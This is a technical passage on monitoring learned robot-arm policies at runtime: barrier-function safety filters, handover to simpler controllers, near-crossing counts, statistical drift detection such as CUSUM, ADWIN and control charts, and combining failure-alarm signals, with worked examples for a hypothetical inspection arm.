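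For the arm, let $h$ be the distance to the zone and $\gamma = 2$ per second. At 0.4 m, the arm may approach at up to 0.8 m/s, so its speed of 0.5 m/s is acceptable. The condition first fails at 0.25 m. The arm reaches that distance after 0.3 s, which is 0.15 s before the last safe moment to brake.

The value of $\gamma$ has to suit the brakes. Following the condition from 0.25 m requires an initial deceleration of $\gamma v = 1$ m/s², exactly what the arm can manage if it reacts at once. With $\gamma = 4$, the condition would hold until 0.125 m and then require 2 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver.

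A monitor can raise an alarm when the condition fails. A *safety filter* goes further and changes the policy's action $a$ to the nearest action $\tilde a$ that satisfies it:

$$\min_{\tilde a} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, \tilde a) + \gamma h(x) \ge 0.$$

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built such a filter from camera data. It covers the whole arm and any object the arm holds. On a benchmark of cluttered scenes, the filter raised the share of rollouts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% for the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, and the model also completed more tasks.

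Filters can also cause deviations. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, point out that a correction can push the robot into states its training data did not cover, where the policy fails. They retrained policies on demonstrations that reached the goal by varied routes. On a real Franka arm with a filter, up to 90% of the retrained policies' rollouts were both safe and successful, compared with 0% for ordinary policies.

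### Testing whether a learned barrier still holds

Engineers can't always write down a barrier function, so some systems learn one from data. It may stop being valid if the robot changes. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a function $B$ that is at least 1 outside the safe region and should not rise on average while the robot works normally. Their monitor resembles a gambler who bets that $B$ will rise. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it at every step:

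$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)\big).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_t$, depends on recent changes in $B$. If the barrier is valid, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches ten. This guarantee requires no calibration rollouts, but the monitor takes time to build up evidence. If the stake grows by 5% a step, it reaches ten after 48 steps.

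Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on $\pi_{0.5}$ with six kinds of fault, such as commands rotated by 180° or a constant force pushing the hand. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. Without the stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty rollouts. The table shows the results with the stop at three thresholds.

| Threshold during the rollout | Upper limit on false alarms per rollout | Faulty rollouts that left the workspace |
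|---|---|---|
| Rising from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Falling from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 |

With the rising threshold, the monitor raised no alarms in fault-free rollouts. In one faulty rollout, it raised an alarm at step 154, and the arm would have left the workspace at step 206 if it had not been stopped. The monitor often missed faults that drove the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

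The monitor also stopped many rollouts that would have stayed inside the workspace. It raised alarms in 137 faulty rollouts, but only 83 would have left the workspace, so at least 54 of the stops were unnecessary. The stops made little difference to task completion, since the faulty robot completed its task in only 12 of the 180 rollouts without them and in ten with them. For someone looking for deviations, most of these alarms were correct because every robot had a fault.

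### Handing over to a simpler controller

*Runtime assurance* lets a learned policy control the robot only while a simpler, verified controller could still bring it back to safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual design, called Simplex, in which a monitor switches from the learned policy to the simpler controller when necessary.

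The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the robot reaches the limit. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, calculate in advance the set of states from which that controller is certain to recover. While the robot runs, the monitor predicts the robot's next state and switches if that state is outside this set.

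They tested the design on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. In simulations that used the same equations as the monitor, looking 0.05 s ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. They then drove a real robot in circles and injected five to ten faults in each test. The table shows the total results over nine tests for each look-ahead time.

| Look-ahead | Switches to the simple controller | Limit violations | Largest distance from the path |
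|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The real robot needed 15 times the look-ahead that was enough in the matched simulation, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip. A proof that a controller is safe therefore depends on how well its model matches the robot, and wear can worsen that match.

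The results do not give a clear rate of false interventions. With a look-ahead of 0.5 s, the three tests on the widest circle had 80 switches but at most 30 faults, so at least 50 switches were either repeated responses to the same fault or unnecessary. Jäger and colleagues identify one false switch, which happened when the navigation software recalculated the path.

Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban track. In three runs, the simple controller took over three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. This count leaves out switches at the start and end of each run, which they attribute to jumps in the path data. An owner would have to deal with those switches too.

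*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) measures harmful interventions more directly by comparing paired episodes with and without a filter. The filter, which used an exact simulator to look ahead, raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one set of 500 pairs, it made 122 unsafe episodes safe and seven safe ones unsafe. A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than a forecast of how well a filter would work on one.

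### Wrong behaviour within every limit

Written operating limits cover only what the engineers thought to forbid, which leaves out most mistakes. For example, if the inspection arm gently puts a cracked housing in the tray for sound ones, it breaks no limit on speed, force or position.

*WAtcher* (2026) measures this gap. A check based on geometry, joint limits and the edges of the table reduced the number of trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11 out of 400, but reduced the number in which an object lost its support only from 56 to 49. A learned monitor that forecast the outcome of each action chunk cut the number with lost support to 25, while rejecting the same share of chunks. Losing support depends on how objects rest on each other, which a limit on the arm's position does not capture.

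### Limits that are too wide or too tight

Written limits involve the same trade-off between early warnings and false alarms as any other threshold. If the arm normally passes 12 cm from a zone, give or take 3 cm, it would break a minimum distance of 10 cm in about a quarter of rollouts.

The right margin can also change with the job. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), a margin chosen for one payload could need retuning for another. Many of the hazardous events happened while the payload was still clear of the battery terminals, so a monitor that waited for contact would have missed them.

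### Conditions that are hard to measure

Checking an operating limit is only as reliable as the sensor used. The light meter over the belt may read an acceptable 700 lux while a polished housing reflects a lamp straight into the camera. A program could look for glare by counting overexposed pixels, but it would then rely on images from the camera affected by the glare. A second camera at another angle would be a better check.

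Filters that depend on images have a similar problem. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters given the exact positions of obstacles reduced collisions, but filters working from images still had high collision rates on two tasks. A filter can also be wrong about scenes absent from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a Franka arm pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. A filter that did not account for its own uncertainty treated unfamiliar actions as safe and failed to prevent a collapse.

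### Limits that someone has changed

If an update or an intruder moves the forbidden zone half a metre away, the arm can enter the old zone without setting off an alarm. The recorded margin would jump by half a metre even though the arm moved as before, so engineers should log the limit with each measurement. They can also keep a signed copy of the limits and compare it with the active limits whenever the robot starts.

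Storing the limits on separate hardware makes them harder to change by accident. NVIDIA sells a robot computer whose safety processor has its own power supply and clock and is physically isolated from the main processor. This separation could protect the limits from a faulty policy update, though not from someone with permission to change the safety software.

An update to the policy can also make an unchanged filter unsuitable. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a filter trained in advance reduced the share of safe rollouts in one task from 57.8% to 18.2%, while a version that kept adapting to the current policy raised it to 80.2%. But an adapting filter could gradually accept a deviation as normal, so engineers would still need a fixed written limit.

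### A rising count of near-crossings

A robot that works well rarely crosses its operating limits, so counting crossings reveals little until something is badly wrong. *Near-crossings*, in which the margin to a limit falls below a warning level without reaching zero, happen more often, so counting them can reveal a change sooner.

Suppose the inspection arm's smallest margin in each rollout averages 12 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The engineers count every rollout in which this margin is between 0 and 5 cm. A slipping joint then reduces the average to 9 cm. If the margins follow a bell curve and the arm handles 600 housings an hour, the counts change as follows.

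| Average margin | Near-crossings | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | About 6 an hour | One in 53 hours |
| 9 cm | About 54 an hour | One in 74 minutes |

In the first ten minutes after the change, the arm would have about nine near-crossings instead of one. On average, more than an hour would pass before the first crossing.

The type of limit can suggest the cause. More near-crossings of a temperature limit suggest friction or a blocked fan, while more at one edge of the workspace suggest a calibration error or that the parts have moved. Engineers should divide the count by the number of rollouts, because a busier day brings more near-crossings even if the arm has not changed.

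A safety filter can keep crossings at zero while the policy behaves steadily worse, so the number and size of its corrections should be recorded separately. In the battery-recycling experiments, small corrections could also keep the payload close to the limit, whereas retreating moved it away. A robot that stays close to the limit might cross the warning level dozens of times in a minute. To avoid counting one long approach many times, a new near-crossing should be counted only after the margin has clearly recovered.

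## Performance drift over days and weeks

Counting near-crossings works because it combines weak evidence from hundreds of rollouts. An owner can do the same with the results of the work, such as how many housings reach the right tray and how long each one takes. These results usually change later than signals inside the robot, but they measure what the owner is paying for, and recording them doesn't require access to the policy.

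### Results worth tracking

| Result | What a change can reveal | What can hide or imitate a change |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The robot does its job less well | Retries that rescue failed attempts |
| Cycle time | Hesitation or slower movement | Waiting for parts or people |
| Retries | Poorer aim or grip | An update that changes when the robot tries again |
| Human interventions | Situations the robot can't get out of | A more cautious operator |
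| Motor current | Friction, wear or heavier loads | Temperature |
| Share of parts flagged as defective | A change in the parts or in the inspection | Two changes that cancel out |

Retries can hide a decline in performance if only the overall success rate is tracked. Suppose the inspection arm grasps a housing on the first attempt 95% of the time and may try three times. If the gripper wears and that figure falls to 85%, the share of housings it never picks up rises only from about 0.01% to 0.34%, if the attempts are independent. Missed first attempts rise from 30 an hour to 90, which is much easier to notice.

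Some failures are also more serious than others. A warehouse robot can try again if an item stays in its container, as *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) points out, but a person may have to remove an item that falls on the floor. A steady success rate could therefore hide a shift towards more serious failures.

Interventions need a written definition, or a change of operator can look like a change in the robot. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a task, or an operator stops it and it needs outside help to recover.

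### Inputs, right answers and the machine

A robot's results can change because its inputs have changed, for example when a supplier delivers shinier housings. They can also change because the right answer for the same input has changed, as when a customer starts to reject scratches that used to be acceptable. A change in the machine itself, such as a worn joint, can also affect them.

Statisticians write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the right answer. A change in the inputs is a change in $P(x)$, and a change in the right answer for a given input is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, or *concept drift*. Haze on the lens can cause both, because the images look different and a housing that looks sound in them is more likely to be cracked than when the lens was clear.

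The remedy depends on whether the model's inputs have changed or the rule for the right answer has. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested this on artificial data. After the rule had changed, retraining raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 86%. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Detectors that counted the model's errors could not distinguish the two cases, and a detector that monitored only the inputs missed every change of rule.

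Changes in the machine can be temporary. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* that temperature alters gearbox friction and makes a robot's movements less accurate. They add that standard industrial robots have no sensors to measure this temperature. *AutoEval* (2025) is a system that tests policies on real robot arms without supervision. Its scores stayed consistent for eight hours, then drifted as the motors overheated.

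A fixed test movement helps to distinguish changes in the robot from changes in its work. *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) proposes stopping a robot periodically to measure its accuracy on the same set of tasks, because data from varied jobs are hard to compare. If the inspection arm needs more motor current than before to make the same unloaded movement at the same temperature, the parts on the belt are not the cause.

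The pattern of drift over time is also a clue to its cause. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. A bad update usually causes sudden drift, haze causes incremental drift as it builds up, and sunlight through the factory roof causes drift that recurs every summer.

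### When the inspection arm flags fewer parts

The arm normally flags 2% of housings as cracked. Suppose haze on the lens halves this to 1%. Each housing gives a yes-or-no reading, so the average evidence per housing is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates:

$$D = 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.02} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.98} \approx 0.0031.$$

If the engineers accept one false alarm per 100,000 parts, the approximate formula for CUSUM's delay gives

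$$\frac{\ln(100{,}000)}{0.0031} \approx 3{,}700 \text{ parts},$$

or about six hours at 600 parts an hour. If the true share of cracked housings is still 2%, the arm will have put about 37 of them in the tray for sound parts by then.

The formula's threshold of $\ln(100{,}000)$ guarantees a gap of at least 100,000 parts between false alarms, but with such rare flags the actual gap would be far longer. Engineers who tuned CUSUM to a gap of exactly 100,000 parts could use a lower threshold and detect the change sooner. The table compares the two thresholds for drops of different sizes.

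| New flag rate | Evidence per part | Delay from the formula | Average delay with exact tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0031 | 3,700 parts (6 hours) | About 1,600 parts (3 hours) |
| 1.5% | 0.00070 | 16,500 parts (28 hours) | About 5,000 parts (8 hours) |
| 1.8% | 0.00011 | 109,000 parts (a week) | About 17,000 parts (28 hours) |

Small drops take much longer to detect because each part provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of the drop. Both columns assume that the engineers know in advance how large a drop to look for, and that results are independent from one part to the next.

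A continuous measurement usually provides more evidence per part than a rare yes-or-no result. With the same limit on false alarms, the formula gives a detection delay of about 580 parts, or one hour, when cycle time increases by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Better parts or missed cracks

A fall from 2% to 1% could also mean that the foundry has improved its castings. Counting more flags cannot show which explanation is correct, because both produce the same stream of flags. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends investigating any sudden change in how often an inspection model flags defects. That includes falls, even though they look like good news.

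The quickest check, which takes one minute, is to put ten housings with known cracks on the belt. If haze makes the arm miss half of all cracks, the chance that it still flags all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The test parts must include the faint cracks that haze is most likely to hide, because an arm that catches ten wide cracks may still miss every hairline one. Engineers should also keep these parts out of the training data, since the model could learn to recognise them individually.

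Checking a sample by hand takes more work. If 1% of all housings have cracks that the robot misses, people would need to check about 300 housings from the sound tray to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But because the sample comes from real production, it can reveal kinds of defect that nobody thought to include among the test parts.

The sample must be random. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns of bias when a model's decisions determine which answers people check. If the factory's staff checked only the flagged housings, they might find every flag correct and not notice that the arm had missed half of the cracks.

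A second inspection avoids this problem if it covers every part and does not share the first one's weakness. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory trial in which a robot soldered cables to motors, which then went through the factory's usual tests. Staff hung a 2.5 kg weight from the cables for a minute and measured the electrical resistance between them. Neither test depends on the robot's camera. A second camera behind the same dusty window would be a poor choice for the inspection arm, because the dust would affect both cameras.

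### Results that arrive late

Most direct measures of accuracy need a *label*, the right answer for each part, and labels often arrive late. The label delay adds to the detection delay. Oda tested a detector that normally took 1,300 readings to detect a changed rule. It took 2,300 readings when labels arrived 1,000 readings late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 readings late.

If the factory learns about missed cracks only when customers return housings two weeks later, a monitor based on returns can't raise an alarm during those two weeks. The arm would sort 67,200 housings in that time, working one eight-hour shift a day. At a 1% miss rate, about 670 of them would be cracked housings in the wrong tray.

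*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a longer wait for labels, using a model for mental-health decisions. A detector monitored the model's precision, the share of its positive results that were correct, for a fall of more than 5%. It raised an alarm soon after the decline began when labels arrived immediately, and several steps later when they took a week. When labels took a month, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended after about 33 days.

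Monitors that need no labels are faster but can detect less. In the same study, none gave a reliable signal while precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. They can also react to differences that don't matter, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for changed inputs was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

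### Control charts

A *control chart* plots one result per period, such as the number of parts flagged each day, between limits that are usually three standard deviations above and below the normal average. For a count of flagged parts out of $n$, with a normal share $p$, the limits are

$$np \pm 3\sqrt{np(1-p)}.$$

In an eight-hour shift, the arm sorts 4,800 housings and normally flags about 96, with a standard deviation of 9.7. Limits three standard deviations either side of 96 are about 67 and 125. With the haze, the arm would flag 48 on average, so the first full shift would almost certainly trigger an alarm.

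Plotting the count every hour would be much worse. The arm normally flags 12 parts an hour, and the lower limit is 1.7, so only a count of zero or one would trigger an alarm. Even with the haze, that happens in only 1.7% of hours, so the average wait would be about 59 hours. For rare events, a longer period or a cumulative test works better than frequent checks of small counts.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for robot arms. A program tracks the success rate over the last 100 cycles for each type of job, and gives a warning if the rate falls by 5% and a critical alarm if it falls by 10%. The number of false warnings depends on the robot's normal success rate. If the drops are measured in percentage points, about 7% of non-overlapping 100-cycle windows would trigger a warning by chance for a robot that normally succeeds 90% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for one that normally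 succeeds 99% of the time.

Control charts, like CUSUM, assume that the normal level is known and stable and that readings are independent. When cracked housings come in batches, the daily count varies more than the formula predicts, which causes false alarms. Engineers can instead calculate the limits from the actual variation between normal days.

Raw robot signals violate the assumptions even more clearly. Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026), in *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, note that a joint's torque jumps between separate levels as the robot waits, moves or holds a load, so CUSUM would raise an alarm at every jump. Plotting one summary value for each completed cycle removes most of these jumps.

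### The adaptive-window test ADWIN

Engineers do not always know the normal level of performance or how fast it might change. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduces ADWIN, a test that estimates the level from a window of recent data and adjusts the window's length automatically. The window grows while nothing changes. The test splits it into an older and a newer part at many points and compares their averages. If the difference is too large at any split, the test reports a change and discards the oldest data.

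In its basic form, the test for readings between 0 and 1 is

$$|\bar x_0 - \bar x_1| > \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}.$$

Here $\bar x_0$ and $\bar x_1$ are the averages of the two parts, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are their sizes, $n$ is the size of the whole window, and $\delta$ sets the risk of a false alarm the engineers will accept. The limit is large when either part is short and shrinks as both grow.

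This flexibility makes the test slower. With $\delta = 0.002$ and a long record of normal work, the basic form would need roughly 100,000 parts to detect the arm's fall from 2% to 1%. It needs so many because it allows for the largest variation possible between 0 and 1, and a flag that appears in 2% of cases varies far less. Versions that use the measured variance would need roughly 5,000 to 10,000 parts, which is still more than a tuned CUSUM needs.

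Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on ADWIN's rates of false alarms and missed changes, but the proofs assume independent readings. In Oda's tests on artificial data, ADWIN monitored a model's errors. It raised false alarms in 18% of runs and missed 60% of one kind of change. These figures are only a rough guide, because Oda was comparing ADWIN with a new method and used ten runs for each kind of data.

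Software settings can also delay detection. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spot Paradox* that a popular software library runs the test only once every 32 readings by default. The arm would sort 32 housings in about three minutes, so the delay would be negligible, but it would matter for a robot that completes one task an hour.

### Baselines that absorb the change

Many dashboards compare today's result with the average of the past week. This comparison adapts to harmless changes, but it can hide slow drift. If haze lowers the arm's flag rate by 0.02 percentage points a day, each day's rate is only about 0.08 points below the average of the previous seven. Ordinary daily variation is about 0.2 points, so a three-standard-deviation limit would almost never detect the drift.

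A fixed baseline of 2% would work better. The rate would reach the control chart's lower limit after about 30 days, by which time the arm would have missed roughly 450 cracked housings. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart could detect the drift earlier.

*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds do not suit constantly fluctuating industrial data, and uses thresholds that adjust as conditions change. An owner can use an adaptive threshold to detect sudden changes and a fixed baseline, recorded when the robot is accepted, to detect slow ones.

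A model that keeps learning can adapt to a change before a drift detector flags it. Minato and colleagues applied CUSUM to the errors of a continuously updated classifier. When a change raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, CUSUM with a high threshold detected it in none of 100 cases, because the classifier adapted before enough errors had accumulated. With a lower threshold, CUSUM missed 8% of such changes but 96% of even larger ones, because the classifier adapted to those faster. The tests used artificial data with immediate labels. A robot whose success rate recovers could still have learned to move differently, so its owner should log each update as well as the results.

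### Seasons and updates

*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) lists seasonal light, material batches and gradual sensor degradation among the changes that alter what a normal product looks like to an inspection system. Engineers can allow for regular patterns by comparing periods with similar conditions, such as the first hour of each Monday, when the gearboxes are equally cold. Yearly patterns are harder because engineers can't separate a summer effect from ageing in the first year. Comparing two arms in the same light can help, as it does with average confidence.

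Engineers need a new baseline after a software update, but if they calculate it from the first week's results, any fault the update introduced becomes part of the baseline. They can avoid this by running the same test parts before and after the update and keeping the original results for comparison. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a physical acceptance test before a robot returns to service with its previous software, and the same precaution makes sense for new software.

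*Physical AI* also warns that a rise in a fleet's average performance can hide a decline in arms with one version of the gripper. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 95% to 97% on 18 arms but lowers it to 85% on two arms with an older gripper. The fleet's average still rises to 95.8%, so the owner needs separate figures for each hardware version to see the decline.

A change of task or policy can also make a failure monitor nearly useless. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, switching the task or policy version without signalling the change to the monitor. A monitor fitted to the old task had an AUROC of 0.62 on that task but only 0.54 after a switch. Refitting its last layer after every success or failure raised this to 0.66, which is still too low to rely on. A monitor that was reset at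 the moment of the switch reached 0.61.

Their alarm threshold also adapts, using only successful runs. A false alarm raises it by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the changes balance when one success in ten causes an alarm. In simulation, this kept false alarms near the 10% target except when two kinds of drift occurred at once. However, the monitor can come to treat jerky but successful movement as normal, as it can when recalibrated on new scenes.

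### Evidence from factories and warehouses

There is little published evidence on how soon owners of working robots detect drift. The closest study is by Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues, who used data from a car manufacturer with about 5,000 industrial robots. They selected 21 robots with records of up to three years. Five had confirmed mechanical failures and 16 had none.

The data were differences between commanded and measured torque in each joint, recorded five times a second. The method groups every three successive values into a point and divides the space of possible points into small cells. During a healthy period, it records which cells contain points. Afterwards, the health score is the share of the last 5,000 points, about 17 minutes of data, that fall in cells that had been empty before.

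On average, the score's rank correlation with time was 0.61, where 1 would mean a steady rise or fall. The next-best of the ten comparison methods had 0.59. This suggests that wear measurably changes the torque long before some failures, but the study didn't measure how many days' warning the score gives or how often it would cause a false alarm. With only five failures, any estimate of the warning time would be uncertain. The method also needs a new record of healthy operation whenever someone reprograms the robot.

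To measure lead time, a study would need a precise rule for what counts as a warning. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) uses a strict rule, counting a failure as detected only if the alarm stays on continuously until the failure.

Larger studies of working robots mostly address questions other than drift. *Stow* (2025) classified the outcomes of 100,000 attempts to pack items in a warehouse, and people confirmed every label. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) used over two million picks in test cells to show that a new method reduced failures by 20%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studied how 96 robots could learn from each other. Records this large could be used to test drift detection well, but these studies used them to improve the robots.

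In the soldering trial, the robot completed 322 of 324 operations in about five hours, a success rate of 99.4%. The true failure rate could still be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.2%, so the trial is too small to provide a precise baseline for detecting a later decline.

For industrial vision, the evidence comes mainly from benchmarks. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) added noise, blur and other distortions to product images. One defect detector's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.74 and another's from 0.91 to 0.49, which is no better than chance. On a different dataset, real changes in background, lighting and camera angle had a much smaller effect, at most four percentage points for the three detectors tested. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspection models that learn over time, acknowledges that public datasets only partly reflect how real production lines change.

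### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025) is a guide to using AI to run physical equipment. It is written for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, but much of it also applies to factory robots. Nine government agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, including CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart.

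The guidance lists model drift as a risk. It describes drift as a loss of accuracy caused by new data that the training data did not represent, and notes that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. Possible consequences include lower productivity and reduced safety.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to maintain a "known good state or thresholds for safe behavior". They recommend operating bounds for detecting drift, regularly reviewed performance indicators, and thresholds for returning to a system without AI. As an example, they describe a maintenance-prediction system in which statistical process control, a family of methods that includes control charts, is used to find outliers in the predicted downtime.

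The guidance gives principles, so each owner still has to choose the numbers. It says owners should compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, because false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime. With one false alarm per 100,000 parts, the inspection arm would raise about 12 false alarms in a year of 250 eight-hour shifts. If its lens hazes over once a year, only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

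## Combining the signals and deciding when to act

Requiring a second signal before raising an alarm can remove some false alarms. Suppose two signals, unfamiliar images and scattered plans, are independent of each other in both successful and failed rollouts. If each goes off in 10% of successes, both go off in only 1%. But if each catches 90% of failures, requiring both catches only 81%. An alarm on *either* signal catches 99% of failures but goes off in 19% of successes. Real signals are not independent, so only tests can show how well each rule works.

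### Requiring both signals

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues published in 2025, raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar, as measured by random network distillation, and action-chunk entropy is high. They tested it on three simulated tasks (pushing blocks into boxes, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They calibrated it on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The tests used 1,500 simulated rollouts, but only 20 for each real task.

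The table shows averages over the five tasks. The last column gives the alarm time in detected failures, as a share of the longest time allowed. Thresholds are either constant throughout the rollout or set separately for each step (per-step).

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, per-step threshold | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 30% |
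| Action entropy alone | 92% | 56% | 0.74 | 25% |
| Unfamiliar input alone | 89% | 45% | 0.67 | 18% |
| Either signal, per-step threshold | 100% | 5% | 0.53 | 2% |
| Both signals, constant threshold | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 45% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 43% | 0.68 | 20% |

Unfamiliar input gives an earlier warning than high entropy but is less reliable, because a policy can often cope with a new scene. Waiting for both signals delays the alarm from 18% to 30% of the way through the time allowed, but interrupts fewer successful rollouts.

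With per-step thresholds, raising an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold, rather than only when both do, cuts the share of successful rollouts without an alarm from 65% to 5%. The monitor then catches every failure, after 2% of the time allowed, but only because it raises an alarm in nearly every rollout. A constant threshold makes the "either" rule more usable, although it still interrupts more than half of the successful rollouts.

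The "both" rule also keeps the conformal guarantee on false alarms. If each signal exceeds its threshold in at most a share $\delta$ of normal rollouts, then both exceed their thresholds in at most the same share. An "either" rule doubles the limit to $2\delta$. The guarantee does not cover the per-step threshold, which gave FIPER its best result.

About four fifths of FIPER's average gain in balanced accuracy over action entropy alone comes from the chair task, where FIPER scored 0.96 and entropy 0.80. That test had only 20 rollouts, so the difference amounts to a handful of successes. On the pretzel task, FIPER scored 0.85 and entropy 0.82, and on the three simulated tasks they were almost equal (0.66 and 0.65, 0.73 and 0.73, 0.71 and 0.71). Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same five tasks, so all the figures are somewhat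 optimistic.

An accuracy of 0.78 would produce many false alarms on a production line. If the inspection arm fails on 2% of its 600 housings an hour, a monitor with FIPER's average rates would catch 11 of the 12 failures and raise about 206 false alarms each hour. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may be too low for an assembly line. They suggest that early warnings may justify more false alarms in surgery or when people work beside the robot. In logistics, where a misplaced object is rarely dangerous and a person has to check each alarm, they favour raising alarms more cautiously.

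### Forecasting what a proposed action will do

ReAP, the monitor that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, works better when either of its two scores can trigger an alarm. Its detector scores the risk in the current image, and its predictor scores the policy's proposed action chunk before the robot carries it out. If the gripper is about to close beside a housing, for example, the current image may look normal even though the proposed movement is wrong.

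The detector compresses the image into a short list of numbers $z_t$, and a small network $g$ turns this list into a risk between 0 and 1. During training, the target is 0 for every image from a successful rollout. In a failed rollout it rises steadily from 0 at the first image to 1 at the last, so nobody has to mark the onset. The researchers then freeze the detector and train the predictor to estimate how the next $H$ actions, $A_t$, will change the list. In outline,

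$$\hat z_{t+H} = z_t + \Delta(z_t, A_t), \qquad \text{forecast risk} = g(\hat z_{t+H}).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the predicted change. The predictor doesn't generate a future image, so it adds only about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that $\pi_{0.5}$ takes to plan.

Liu and colleagues compared the two rules on LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA and $\pi_0$. The table shows the counts from one training run at one threshold setting.

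| Policy | Rule | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Both | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| OpenVLA | Either | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| $\pi_0$ | Both | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 |
| $\pi_0$ | Either | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |

Raising an alarm when either signal fired gave higher timestep-wise accuracy than requiring both in all four of ReAP's simulated settings, whereas requiring both worked better for FIPER. This is probably because ReAP learns from failed rollouts and FIPER does not. With OpenVLA, ReAP's detector alone raised an alarm in 14 of 75 successful rollouts and its predictor alone in 13, so accepting either signal added few false alarms. FIPER's signals go off in about half of all successful rollouts, so it needs the second signal to filter out false alarms.

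The measure also favours "either", because it gives failures and successes equal weight however rare failures are. At the inspection arm's 2% failure rate, the OpenVLA figures imply that "either" would catch about three more failures an hour than "both" and raise about 118 more false alarms. With the $\pi_0$ figures, it would also catch about three more failures but raise only 13 more false alarms. An owner therefore has to make this comparison using the robot's own policy and failure rate.

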